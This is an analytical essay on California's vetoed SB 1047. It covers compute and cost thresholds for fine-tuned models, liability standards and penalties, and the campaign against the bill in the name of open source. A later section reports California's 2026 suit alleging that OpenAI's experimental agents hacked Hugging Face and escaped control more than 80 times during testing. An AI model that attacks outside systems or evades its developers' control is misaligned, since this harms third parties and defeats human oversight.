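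Ten million dollars would have paid for 4 million chip-hours, or about 6 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the compute threshold. At these prices, the $10 million condition would have had no effect, because someone would have had to spend about $52 million on fine-tuning to reach the threshold and become a developer.

The price is an assumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. Pistillo and Villalobos, in a paper on compute thresholds, estimate that 10^26 operations cost around $100 million. At that price, 3 × 10^25 operations would cost about $30 million, still well above $10 million.

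Here is how three fine-tunes of a model originally trained with 10^26 operations would have fared at $2.50 an hour:

| Cost of fine-tuning | Operations | Share of original training | Who answers under the enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.9 × 10^22 | 0.03 percent | The original developer, if a court closes the gap |
| $12 million | 6.9 × 10^24 | 7 percent | The original developer |
| $60 million | 3.5 × 10^25 | 35 percent | The fine-tuner |

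The $50,000 job would take 100 chips a little over eight days, which a university group or a small company could manage. The $60 million job would take 10,000 chips a hundred days. Under the introduced text, the original developer would have answered for all three. The June 5 percentage leads to the same results here as the enrolled text, assuming that the original training counted towards coverage, but only because the original was the smallest possible covered model. If training the original had taken 3 × 10^26 operations, the $60 million job would have been about 12 percent of that, and the resulting model would still have been a derivative.

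At the assumed prices, the original developer would have answered for every fine-tune costing between $10 million and about $52 million, including the $12 million one. Mowshowitz's popular summary of the bill, that fine-tunes costing $10 million or more were the fine-tuner's responsibility, was therefore misleading. Calvin's version, that nobody who spent less than $10 million had obligations, was correct, but it does not imply that everybody who spent more did.

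Cheaper computing would have lowered that upper figure. At half the assumed price, 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost $26 million. At 48 cents per chip-hour, about a fifth of the assumed price, they would have cost $10 million, and a developer would have reached both thresholds at once. Below that price, reaching the $10 million threshold would have taken more than 3 × 10^25 operations.

At a price of 25 cents, a budget of $12 million would buy 6.9 × 10^25 operations and make the fine-tuner a developer, which it did not do before. But the job that used to cost $60 million would cost $6 million, so whoever did it would no longer be a developer, and responsibility would return to the company that trained the original. Responsibility for the $50,000 fine-tune would still rest with the original developer.

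From 2027, the Government Operations Agency could have made more fine-tuners responsible by lowering the compute threshold. If renting a chip cost $2.50 an hour, lowering the threshold below about 6 × 10^24 operations would have had no further effect, because fine-tuning with less compute than that would not have met the bill's $10 million cost condition.

### Heavy further training of a smaller model

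All these rules assumed that the fine-tuner started from a covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, considered smaller starting models. A developer with a model below the threshold can train it further instead of building a larger one from scratch. The two rounds of training may together exceed 10^26 operations, although neither does so alone. They concluded that under SB 1047 the further training would apparently not have counted unless the starting model was already covered.

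Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, for example, with 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Another company could have downloaded it and added 7 × 10^25, at a cost of about $120 million on the assumptions above. The resulting model would have been trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, but on this reading the bill would not have covered it.

This reading is open to challenge where a single company does all the training. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting the weights of a covered model or a covered model derivative, so further work on a model too small to be covered was not "fine-tuning". A court might have treated that work as a continuation of the original training and added the two rounds together. But the bill priced computing "at the start of training", which suggests a single run. The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by counting the "cumulative" computation, which Pistillo and Villalobos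 think probably includes fine-tuning.

The loophole is harder to close when two companies share the training. The bill defined a developer as a person who had trained a model with enough computing to pass the thresholds. Meta and the company that continued its work would each have used fewer than 10^26 operations, so the combined model could have been covered without having a developer.

Pistillo and Villalobos did not want to count all fine-tuning, because it usually takes less than 1 percent as much compute as the original training and regulators could not keep track of it. They proposed counting it only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one round or in several. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so their proposal was for the threshold in Biden's executive order, but they discussed the bill because later laws might copy it.

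The 15 percent comes from a calculation about when extra training makes a measurable difference. Researchers measure a language model's "loss", which is roughly how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In the data the two authors used, from a study known as the Chinchilla paper, the loss varied by about 1 percent for reasons unrelated to the amount of training. An improvement of 2 percent was therefore unlikely to be chance. They took the loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power of 0.15, so the increase in compute that lowers it by 2 percent is:

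0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is 14.4 percent more compute, which they rounded up to 15.

The calculation is a reasonable way to tell a continued training run from an ordinary adjustment, but it is a poor guide to danger because it measures general ability. The same paper shows that a small amount of fine-tuning can make a large difference on a narrow task, and it cites one method that greatly improved a model's results using between 0.1 and 1 percent of the original training compute.

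The paper also discusses ways to gain ability without fine-tuning a copy. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a new, smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Pistillo and Villalobos found that the new model could need up to about ten times less computing. A distilled model would not have been a derivative under the enrolled bill, because every item in that definition required a copy of a covered model. If its own training stayed under the thresholds, neither its developer nor the developer of the larger model would have had duties for it. The vague definition in the introduced text might have covered it, since a model trained on another model's outputs is arguably not "entirely independently trained".

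### Who should have been responsible?

The first argument for holding the original developer responsible is that only the developer can hire experts to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, see how far they get, and still decide not to publish the weights.

The number of fine-tuned models is also a practical argument for holding the original developer responsible. Pistillo and Villalobos counted more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Most of the people who made them could not pay for an annual audit, and few of the versions would need one. People who intended harm would not have written a safety protocol just because California required it. A duty on the original developer would have applied to a handful of companies with large budgets, which had created most of the abilities that a fine-tuner draws out.

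The argument for holding the fine-tuner responsible is that it chose the change. A company that trains a model on virology data knows it is doing so and can test the finished version. The original developer has to anticipate that version along with thousands of others, and may be unable to rule out a serious risk from any of them. If the developer must answer for what strangers choose to do with its model, it has a reason to keep the weights private, which would also keep them from everyone who would have used them well.

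This argument is strongest for expensive fine-tunes. A company that can spend $12 million on computing can afford to test what it has made, yet none of the bill's testing or planning requirements would have applied to it. Other laws still would have, since the bill expressly left them in place. For these fine-tunes, the compute threshold looks too high. If $10 million had been the only threshold, as Mowshowitz's summary suggested, responsibility would have passed to companies that knew more about the changes than the original developer did and had the money to examine them.

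The bill could also have required the original developer to test for foreseeable misuse and larger fine-tuners to test their own changes. Its four kinds of derivative did not allow for that division. A fine-tuner had no duties under the bill below the threshold and the full set above it.

But moving the threshold would have changed little in the cases that worried people most. Training away a model's refusals can be cheap, and the original developer would have remained responsible for a $50,000 fine-tune under any threshold the Legislature considered. To shift that responsibility, the Legislature would have had to regulate small companies, university groups and hobbyists, which the bill's supporters and its open-source critics both wanted to avoid. In practice, the choice for cheap modifications was between holding the original developer responsible and holding nobody responsible, apart from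 any criminal or civil liability for the person who misused the copy.

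## What standard of care and what penalties would have applied?

Under the enrolled text, the Attorney General would have had to show that a developer had broken one of its duties, most likely the duty to take reasonable care before release. It would not have been enough that somebody had turned a copy of the developer's model into a weapon. If the developer's failure caused harm, the state could have claimed damages and a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for a later violation. The bill as first written was stricter and would have required developers to certify their models' safety to a new state office under penalty of perjury.

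### Vouching for a model's safety

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 version, a developer that could rule out a hazardous capability would have certified this "positive safety determination" under penalty of perjury before training the model. It would have sent the certificate, with its reasons, to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. A developer that released a model without ever making the determination would have had to certify every year that it was following the rules.

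Perjury means knowingly swearing to something false, so an honest forecast that turned out wrong would not have qualified, despite opponents' claims about prison for developers. The March version also protected good-faith mistakes by treating a developer as compliant if it reported its error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the rules. This would have helped little with published weights, because a stranger's modification might expose the error a year later, when the developer could no longer stop every copy.

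The Division would have reviewed the certificates, advised the Attorney General on possible violations and written safety guidance. Developers would have had to follow that guidance, so it would have worked much like regulation. The Division would also have drafted model jury instructions for lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) proposed to move the Division to the Government Operations Agency and put it under a five-member board. The August amendments abolished the Division, expanded the board to nine members and gave it much less to do. They also removed the perjury clause from the rules for the developer's annual statement, which the chief technology officer or someone more senior would sign and which would now go to the Attorney General.

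| | March 20 version | June 18 proposal | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main standard | Reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, or add safeguards | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Who received the developer's statement | Frontier Model Division | Frontier Model Division, under a board of five | Attorney General |
| Outside audit | "As appropriate" | Certificate from an accredited auditor before release, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
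| Basis of the penalty | Cost of developing the model, without labor | The same | Cost of the computing used in training |

### From assurance to care

"Reasonable assurance" comes from auditing, where it means a high but not absolute level of confidence. In the June text, it described a result. The developer's protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Reasonable care", the ordinary test for negligence, describes conduct. The Senate committee cited the rule behind this test as existing law: the Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill".

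The difference between the two standards matters most for published weights. A company might take every precaution a careful company would and still lack confidence about the versions strangers will make of its model. It would have struggled to meet the June standard but could have met the final one.

The California Legislature kept the separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, which limited the effect of the change. That ban was not worded in terms of care, so a developer that had tested thoroughly and found a serious danger it could not fix would still have had to hold the model back.

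For judging care, the enrolled text listed four considerations, none of them conclusive:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how the protocol and its implementation compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risk.

The comparison with other developers could have hurt a company that published its weights. If its closest rivals all kept their weights private and filtered and monitored every request, the Attorney General could have argued that open release was the less careful choice. The company would have replied that careful testing before release was its substitute for monitoring, and the bill did not settle which argument was right.

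### What the state would have had to prove

Suppose a group downloads a covered model, spends $50,000 removing its refusals and training it on virology data, and makes a pathogen that kills thousands of people. The Attorney General would have had to prove any case against the model's developer, because the bill left the burden of proof where it normally lies, with the party that sues.

The first dispute would probably have been over whether the copy "materially enabled" the attack. The bill did not define the phrase, but its ordinary meaning requires more than trivial help. The exclusion for publicly available information would have applied to information from a published model too small to be covered, such as Llama 3.1 405B. If that model gave an amateur the same instructions, the developer of the larger model would have had a good defense. Each new uncovered model would have broadened this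 defense.

This defense applied only to information a model provided. If a model broke into a power company's network by itself, the harm would come from its actions, so the developer could not defend itself by showing that public libraries carry textbooks on hacking.

The bill excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause that harm. If a criminal connected a covered model to a program that already found and exploited security holes, and used the model only to translate the program's menus, the exclusion would have protected the model's developer. It would not have applied if the model chose the targets and wrote the attack code. The bill also required a connection between the developer's own conduct and the harm, and publishing the weights would usually have been enough to establish one.

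Even after proving all this, the Attorney General would have had to show that the developer's conduct before release violated the law. The developer would have had a strong defense, despite the deaths, if it had hired virologists to fine-tune the model, found that they gained little from it and kept the records. Its defense would have been weak if it had tested only the unmodified model, with its refusals in place.

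To collect the penalty, the state would also have had to show that the violation "causes" the harm. The penalty provision omits the phrase "or materially enabled", but the omission probably would not have made much difference. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in an injury, and a defendant can still meet that test when a criminal's later act contributed to the injury, if the defendant should have foreseen that act.

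### The penalty in dollars

The maximum penalty depended on the original training run:

maximum penalty = rate × operations used in training × market price per operation

The rate was 0.10 for a first violation and 0.30 for any later one. The price was the average for cloud computing at the time of training, so cheaper chips in later years would not have reduced the penalty. On the earlier assumptions, a chip that performs 1.44 × 10^18 useful operations an hour and rents for $2.50, a model trained with 10^26 operations works out as follows:

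Chip-hours: 10^26 ÷ 1.44 × 10^18 ≈ 69.4 million

Computing cost: 69.4 million × $2.50 ≈ $174 million

First violation: 0.10 × $174 million ≈ $17.4 million

Later violation: 0.30 × $174 million ≈ $52 million

The $50,000 that the criminals spent would not have affected the penalty. For a model trained with ten times as much computing, the maximum penalties would have been $174 million for a first violation and $521 million for a later one. The bill did not explain how to count violations, so a developer that skipped its tests and also ignored its protocol might have committed one violation or two.

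A first penalty of $17.4 million would have been only about 3.5 percent of the bill's $500 million damage threshold for treating a cyberattack as a critical harm. Damages could have cost the developer far more, since the bill didn't cap them. The bill also allowed punitive damages, which under California law require malice, oppression or fraud.

But the penalty applied to a violation that caused any death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, even if the harm was smaller than that. If a developer neglected its duties and an attack on a power company caused $50 million in damage as a result, the state could have sought the full 10 percent.

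The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to somebody else in exchange for access to the developer's products. A developer therefore could not have used its licence to make downloaders pay its penalties, though it could still have forbidden dangerous uses and sued people who broke the terms.

### Court orders before anyone is hurt

The August amendments limited the penalty to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, beginning in 2026. A developer that had only failed to write a protocol would not have faced it. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to order the developer to write one, because the enrolled text listed injunctions separately and did not require harm or an imminent threat for them. In the March and June versions, as the two committees summarized them, injunctions, damages and shutdown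 orders required harm or an imminent threat, but the penalty did not.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pressed for a change of this kind. In its July letter, which offered support if the Legislature amended the bill, Anthropic asked for a shift from "prescriptive pre-harm enforcement" to a "deterrence model". Companies would design their own precautions instead of following ones the state dictated in advance. They would do so knowing that they would pay if a disaster showed those precautions to be inadequate.

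Anthropic got much of what it wanted, but not all. Its August 21 letter to Newsom welcomed the end of the Division, said the amendments had "substantially narrowed" enforcement before harm, and judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs (Anthropic, 2024). Its remaining worry was that the Government Operations Agency could set binding requirements for auditors. Because those auditors would check compliance with every duty, including the vague one to take reasonable care, the agency might in effect have decided what reasonable care meant. Anthropic did not expect this to lead to needless enforcement, noting that developers had to undergo the audits but did not have to adopt the auditors' recommendations.

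Deterrence is weaker when the harm is very large, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. A $50 billion judgment deters it no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. That is an argument for acting early, which for a model with published weights means before release. The Attorney General would have received the developer's protocol before training, but the first compliance statement, with the outcome of the risk assessment, was not due until 30 days after release, when an injunction could no longer have recalled the weights.

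### What the law already required

In 2024 a developer already had a general duty of care. Someone injured by a model could sue for negligence, but had to show that the developer's carelessness had caused the injury. They could also try a product liability claim, in which a plaintiff who alleges a defective design or a missing warning may not have to prove carelessness. But courts had not settled whether an AI model was a "product". A manufacturer can also often defend itself by showing that somebody altered the product in a way it could not have foreseen, and a developer could try that defense if the injury involved a fine-tuned copy of its model.

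Supporters could therefore argue that the bill added little. Developers already faced its final standard, and the Assembly committee called the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers claimed to be doing such risk assessments anyway. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that opposed the bill, wrote to Wiener on August 2 that it would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". The firm was objecting to a stricter version of the bill, which had not yet been amended to require reasonable care and remove the Division.

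The supporters were mostly right about how the final text would have affected liability after a disaster, since a company careless enough to break it would probably have been exposed to negligence claims anyway. The bill added more before a disaster, when there is no injured plaintiff to bring an ordinary negligence suit. It also made explicit that a developer's care had to extend to modified copies, which the older law had left unclear. It might also have helped private plaintiffs indirectly, because a missing audit or protocol is much easier to prove than a lack of care. California courts can presume negligence when a defendant breaks a statute and so causes the kind of injury the statute aims to prevent.

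Plaintiffs have since sued under the older law. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped several suits against OpenAI as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines claims of strict product liability, negligence and unfair competition. The court's grouping did not decide the merits of the cases. They also do not test how the law applies to downloaded copies of a model, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself as a service.

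### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its experimental agents hacked Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws. Holtzclaw (2026) explains in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* that the Unfair Competition Law targets unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers the community at large.

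The complaint alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up profits from the risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July.

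So the state could sue and seek orders to prevent future harm without SB 1047, but it lacked information. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with public material and redacted messages. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have demanded the full protocol and the full audit report. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report each incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, though some of the alleged incidents might not have met that standard.

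The penalties differ too. In 2024 the Unfair Competition Law allowed up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that took $1 billion of computation to train could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first violation. The state would still have had to prove a breach. The ban on releasing dangerous models did not cover training and reasonable evaluation, so the case would have depended on whether OpenAI took reasonable care while testing.

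Four days before Bonta sued, several advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Under the Unfair Competition Law, private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties and must show that they themselves lost money or property. State officials do not seem to think lawsuits are enough. In the week of Bonta's suit, a panel appointed by Newsom recommended making safety standards mandatory and cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

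Bonta's case concerns models that OpenAI was running on its own systems. If a stranger had downloaded a model, modified it and used it to attack Hugging Face, the state would have had to link the attack to OpenAI's decision to publish the model. Nuisance law might allow this. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld the liability of companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing the danger, even though other people had bought and applied it. The state had to prove what those companies knew when they promoted the paint, and it would need similar evidence of what a developer knew when it released a model. SB 1047 would have required the developer to record much of that evidence.

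## Who campaigned against the bill in the name of open source, and how?

Venture capitalists led the campaign, above all Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Y Combinator, which funds and trains young startups, recruited founders, and Meta wrote to legislators. Trade associations, free-market think tanks, well-known AI researchers and eight Democratic members of Congress joined them. Many of these opponents thought the state should punish misuse rather than regulate model developers, so open source was only one of their arguments. A smaller group cared mainly about open source and asked for amendments.

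### March to May 2024

The first objections had little to do with open source. Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, wrote to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee on March 11 to oppose the bill. It objected that the bill regulated developers instead of the people who misuse models. It also argued that a positive safety determination was effectively impossible, because developers had to make it before training and account for whatever outside experts might bring out by fine-tuning. The letter mentioned open models only when it called for more frontier models, "open and closed alike".

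Big tech groups had opposed the bill since February, but startups became much louder in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024). Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, had talked to Wiener's office early on, but went public because he felt the office was not taking the community's concerns seriously. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta, IBM and many startups, also began criticizing the bill publicly in May. It argued in an open letter that companies have little or no control over a model after somebody downloads it, yet would bear some responsibility for what people made from it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, called the bill "troubling" and feared it would leave the technology with a few big companies.

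Wiener promised at his May 30 town hall to deal with the open-source objections. The June 5 version limited the shutdown duty and ended the original developer's responsibility for heavily fine-tuned copies, but the campaign kept growing.

### June: the podcast, the founders' letter and Meta

On June 14 ALEC Action (2024), a conservative advocacy group, and representatives of eight organisations warned the Legislature that the threat of criminal and civil liability would hold back open-source AI. R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, also from June, asked for the bill to be substantially changed or withdrawn. Its signers, including the International Center for Law & Economics (2024), accepted that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but predicted that open models near the technical frontier would gradually be phased out.

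Andreessen Horowitz appealed to the public. On June 19 it posted *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024), an interview in which Anjney Midha, one of its partners, called for "zero liability at the model layer" and told people to read the bill, phone their Assembly member and post about it online. The firm also set up a website opposing the bill. From the New World, a newsletter hostile to the bill, listed the site among that spring's successes.

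Midha made three claims that didn't fit the June 5 version, the text in force that day:

- He said developers had to prove that nobody could possibly use their models for the listed harms. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full or practical certainty.
- He said developers would answer for any misuse, even of a model that somebody else had modified. The bill required precautions, and the original developer did not answer for heavily fine-tuned copies.
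- He said the threshold would soon cover many cheaper models, because better methods would let them match a model trained with 10^26 operations. That was a fair criticism of the introduced text. Wiener had since removed the performance clause and added the $100 million condition.

In its letter, also from June, Y Combinator went further on criminal penalties, claiming that software developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". This was false under every version of the bill, since perjury requires a knowingly false statement. Y Combinator asked legislators to place responsibility on those who abuse the tools instead. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* counted more than 130 startup founders among the signers, while Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* reported roughly 140 startups.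 Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, was already making a related case to the federal government. In *Why YC went to DC*, Tan (2024) described meeting White House officials and leaders of both parties to speak for open-source AI and "little tech".

Meta sent Wiener a five-page letter the same month. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, wrote that Meta shared the goal of safe development but objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He also complained that there were no agreed benchmarks for the bill's safety tests. Wiener answered that the bill did not cover startups or ban open-sourcing.

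Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research team, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, also opposed the bill. Ng said he had spoken to Wiener and did not think the amendments answered the concerns of people in tech. He told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that he wanted rules on particular harmful uses, such as fake pornography of real people.

### Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz argue over the text

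Wiener replied to the two investment firms on July 1 in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024). He rejected as false the claims that developers would go to prison for failing to anticipate harm, that the bill would effectively ban open-source releases, and that companies could escape it by leaving California. He said he was still waiting for a detailed proposal from either firm. Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer answered on August 2. By then the July version was the bill's current text, and each side was partly right about it.

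Wiener was right that the bill would not send developers to jail for failing to foresee misuse. a16z conceded that perjury generally requires purposeful conduct and fell back on a narrower complaint. It objected that company officers would have to swear to predictions about the size and likelihood of future harms, and might fear prosecution if they left out some remote disaster. The July text did require a sworn assessment of that kind, so the worry had some basis.

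The firm's argument about startups was weaker. It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. But a startup that made a small change would have stayed far below the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, so it would not have counted as a developer under the bill. The firm correctly noted that this threshold had no cost condition in July.

It then misapplied the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. To show how quickly the bill's reach would spread, it listed Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4 as existing models above that threshold. Those models had used that much computing for their whole training, but the threshold applied only to fine-tuning a covered model, and no publicly known model was covered yet.

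Wiener also overstated his case. He wrote that startups "aren't covered", but the bill had no exemption for startups, and a well-funded one could have trained a covered model. The firm pointed out that several companies in its portfolio had raised well over $100 million for training. That does not show that any of them would have been covered, because a company could raise that much without spending it all on computing for a single model.

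The firm had a better point about the shutdown duty. Wiener said the amended bill made it "crystal clear" that the duty ended when a model left the developer's possession. But as the firm's lawyers noted, the July definition still made the duty depend on the developer's control only for derivatives. Wiener's reading was more sensible, but the text did not state it clearly.

Wiener also wrote, incorrectly, that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The June text allowed civil penalties even if the violation caused no harm.

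Wiener also said the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. The firm replied that the bill's text contained no such test. Neither cited a clause that would have settled the disagreement.

On open source, Wiener pointed to a new advisory council and a board seat for the open-source community. The firm answered that an advisory body could only add burdens, because the bill's duties applied to every covered model anyway. That was a fair criticism of the council, but the firm ignored the changes to the shutdown and fine-tuning rules when it said the bill contained no protections for open-source models. Those changes helped companies that published weights more than anyone else.

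### Critics who asked for amendments

On August 8 three organisations that work on open AI wrote to Wiener in a different tone. Mozilla (2024), the maker of the Firefox browser, signed with EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its models, and Hugging Face. They supported the bill's goals and praised CalCompute. They also believed that the bill as written would harm researchers and small businesses that depend on open models, and they asked for these changes:

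- a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", worked out with developers and academics;
- a second look at duties that a developer acting in good faith might be unable to meet, especially the duty to name tests that would show derivatives to be safe;
- legal requirements for how the Frontier Model Division updated the thresholds, including consultation with the open-source community;
- a broader definition of open-source AI, to include models released with some restrictions on use.

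Hugging Face had taken a similar position in July. Its researcher Yacine Jernite told Goldman that making developers more accountable was consistent with the company's views, but he objected that the drafters had overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and groups of researchers.

The August amendments won over Anthropic but not these critics. When the bill reached Governor Newsom, Mozilla asked him to consider the serious harm it might do to open source. Roll Call (2024) later counted Mozilla among the bill's opponents.

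### Members of Congress

On August 7 Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose and her party's senior member on the House science committee, urged the Legislature to set the bill aside for further study. Lofgren (2024) argued that the science of testing models was too immature for such a law. She expected developers to stop releasing open models if they were liable for other people's misuse, and thought no entrepreneur would build on a model whose developer could switch it off at any time. That last concern applied to downloaded copies only under the broadest reading of the July text, and customers already face that risk with models a developer hosts. Wiener disputed several of her claims four days later in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

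On August 15, Lofgren then asked Newsom to veto the bill, together with seven other California Democrats: Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Members of Congress seldom take sides on a state bill, and Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the letter a rare move. A day later, Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and said it would do more harm than good, as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported.

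Pelosi may have had a personal reason to oppose the bill. Fortune (2024) noted that Wiener hoped to succeed her in Congress and might have had to run against her daughter Christine. This does not establish her motives, and no one reported a similar rivalry between Wiener and the other eight members.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee amended the bill on the day of the congressional letter. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged the amendments on August 19 in a letter to the Assembly's Speaker, Robert Rivas. They welcomed the new public reporting rules and whistleblower protection, and credited Wiener with greatly improving the bill, but still wanted the Assembly to reject it. They wrote that the bill would give developers a reason to keep their most capable models closed, and that anyone could download a model published in another state.

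### The push for a veto

Business groups had meanwhile stopped asking for changes to the bill. The National Venture Capital Association wrote to the chair of the Appropriations Committee on August 6, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked Newsom for a veto, arguing in part that developers of open models might find the rules impossible to follow. On August 27, the day before the Assembly vote, eight groups made the same request in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They included R Street, Chamber of Progress, NetChoice, TechFreedom and Lengerich's Context Fund.

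In September opponents circulated a veto petition, *Open Letter*, which had 228 entries by September 16, at least four of them duplicates. The first three signers were Berkeley professors, Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia, but most came from companies and investment firms. LeCun signed, as did three people from Andreessen Horowitz and its crypto arm, and seven from Black Forest Labs, which makes image-generating models. Several signers added messages about open source. Gonzalez wrote that the bill would end the open development that AI safety research depends on, and the founder of Nous Research said his company had begun moving its offices out of California.

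These letters shared much of their language. The petition repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from Andreessen Horowitz's June open letter warning that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development". NVCA (2024), the venture capital association's August letter, reuses a whole sentence about "severe unintended consequences" from the June coalition letter, and still calls the bill by its old title. The August 27 letter takes its praise of California's tech economy from Chamber of Progress's March letter. The number of letters is therefore a poor measure of how many groups had studied the bill for themselves, though lobbyists often share drafts and people who sign a common text may well believe it.

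Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Ng (2024) opened *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* with "We won!" and thanked the people he thought responsible. They included Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, for organizing the community; Tan, for bringing in Y Combinator; Lengerich, for legal analysis; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, for championing openness; and Li and her Stanford institute, who had "connected with politicians". Ng took part in the campaign and may have given others in it too much credit. Delangue's inclusion also shows how readily the leading opponents counted people who had asked for amendments as allies.

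### The supporters' campaign

Wiener had fewer companies on his side but many scientists. Hinton and Bengio renewed their support in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI and accused it of breaking its own safety procedures, backed the bill partly for its whistleblower protections. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception*, an article attacking Andreessen Horowitz's campaign, that more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also endorsed it. Some of them were disagreeing with their employers, since Meta and Google had both written against the bill and OpenAI sent a letter opposing it in August.

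Elon Musk's support surprised people who saw the bill as a project of Democrats hostile to the tech industry. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, also cited an endorsement from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, and an open letter from people in show business. The union's own letter seemed to be more about AI copies of actors' voices than about catastrophic risk.

The sponsors spent much of their effort correcting claims about the bill. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice publicly answered the members of Congress. In *Setting the Record Straight*, he said he was surprised that a deadlocked Congress would try to obstruct a state. He also disputed the members' statement that developers would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist, telling Lovely that some guidance did exist and that the bill did not require anyone to follow it.

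Lovely went further and called the claim about shutdowns and open source a lie. That is too harsh for most of the period, because the bill's wording could be read to support the claim until the August 22 version. The claims about prison and about proving a model harmless were false from the start.

### Money and other interests

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, and described itself as a leading investor in open-source developers. Startups that build on free models avoid the cost of training their own, so the firm stood to lose if companies like Meta stopped publishing weights. Lovely reported that the firm also hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report what they spend each quarter and which bills they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill, so the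 total spent on lobbying over SB 1047 can't be calculated from the filings.

Open release was central to Meta's AI business. The Markup reported that Llama had been downloaded more than 300 million times by August and that Meta had gone further than its competitors in releasing its language models. Google and OpenAI kept their leading models private, so they had less reason to oppose the bill for the sake of open source. Chamber of Progress has corporate partners but says in *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) that they have no vote on its positions.

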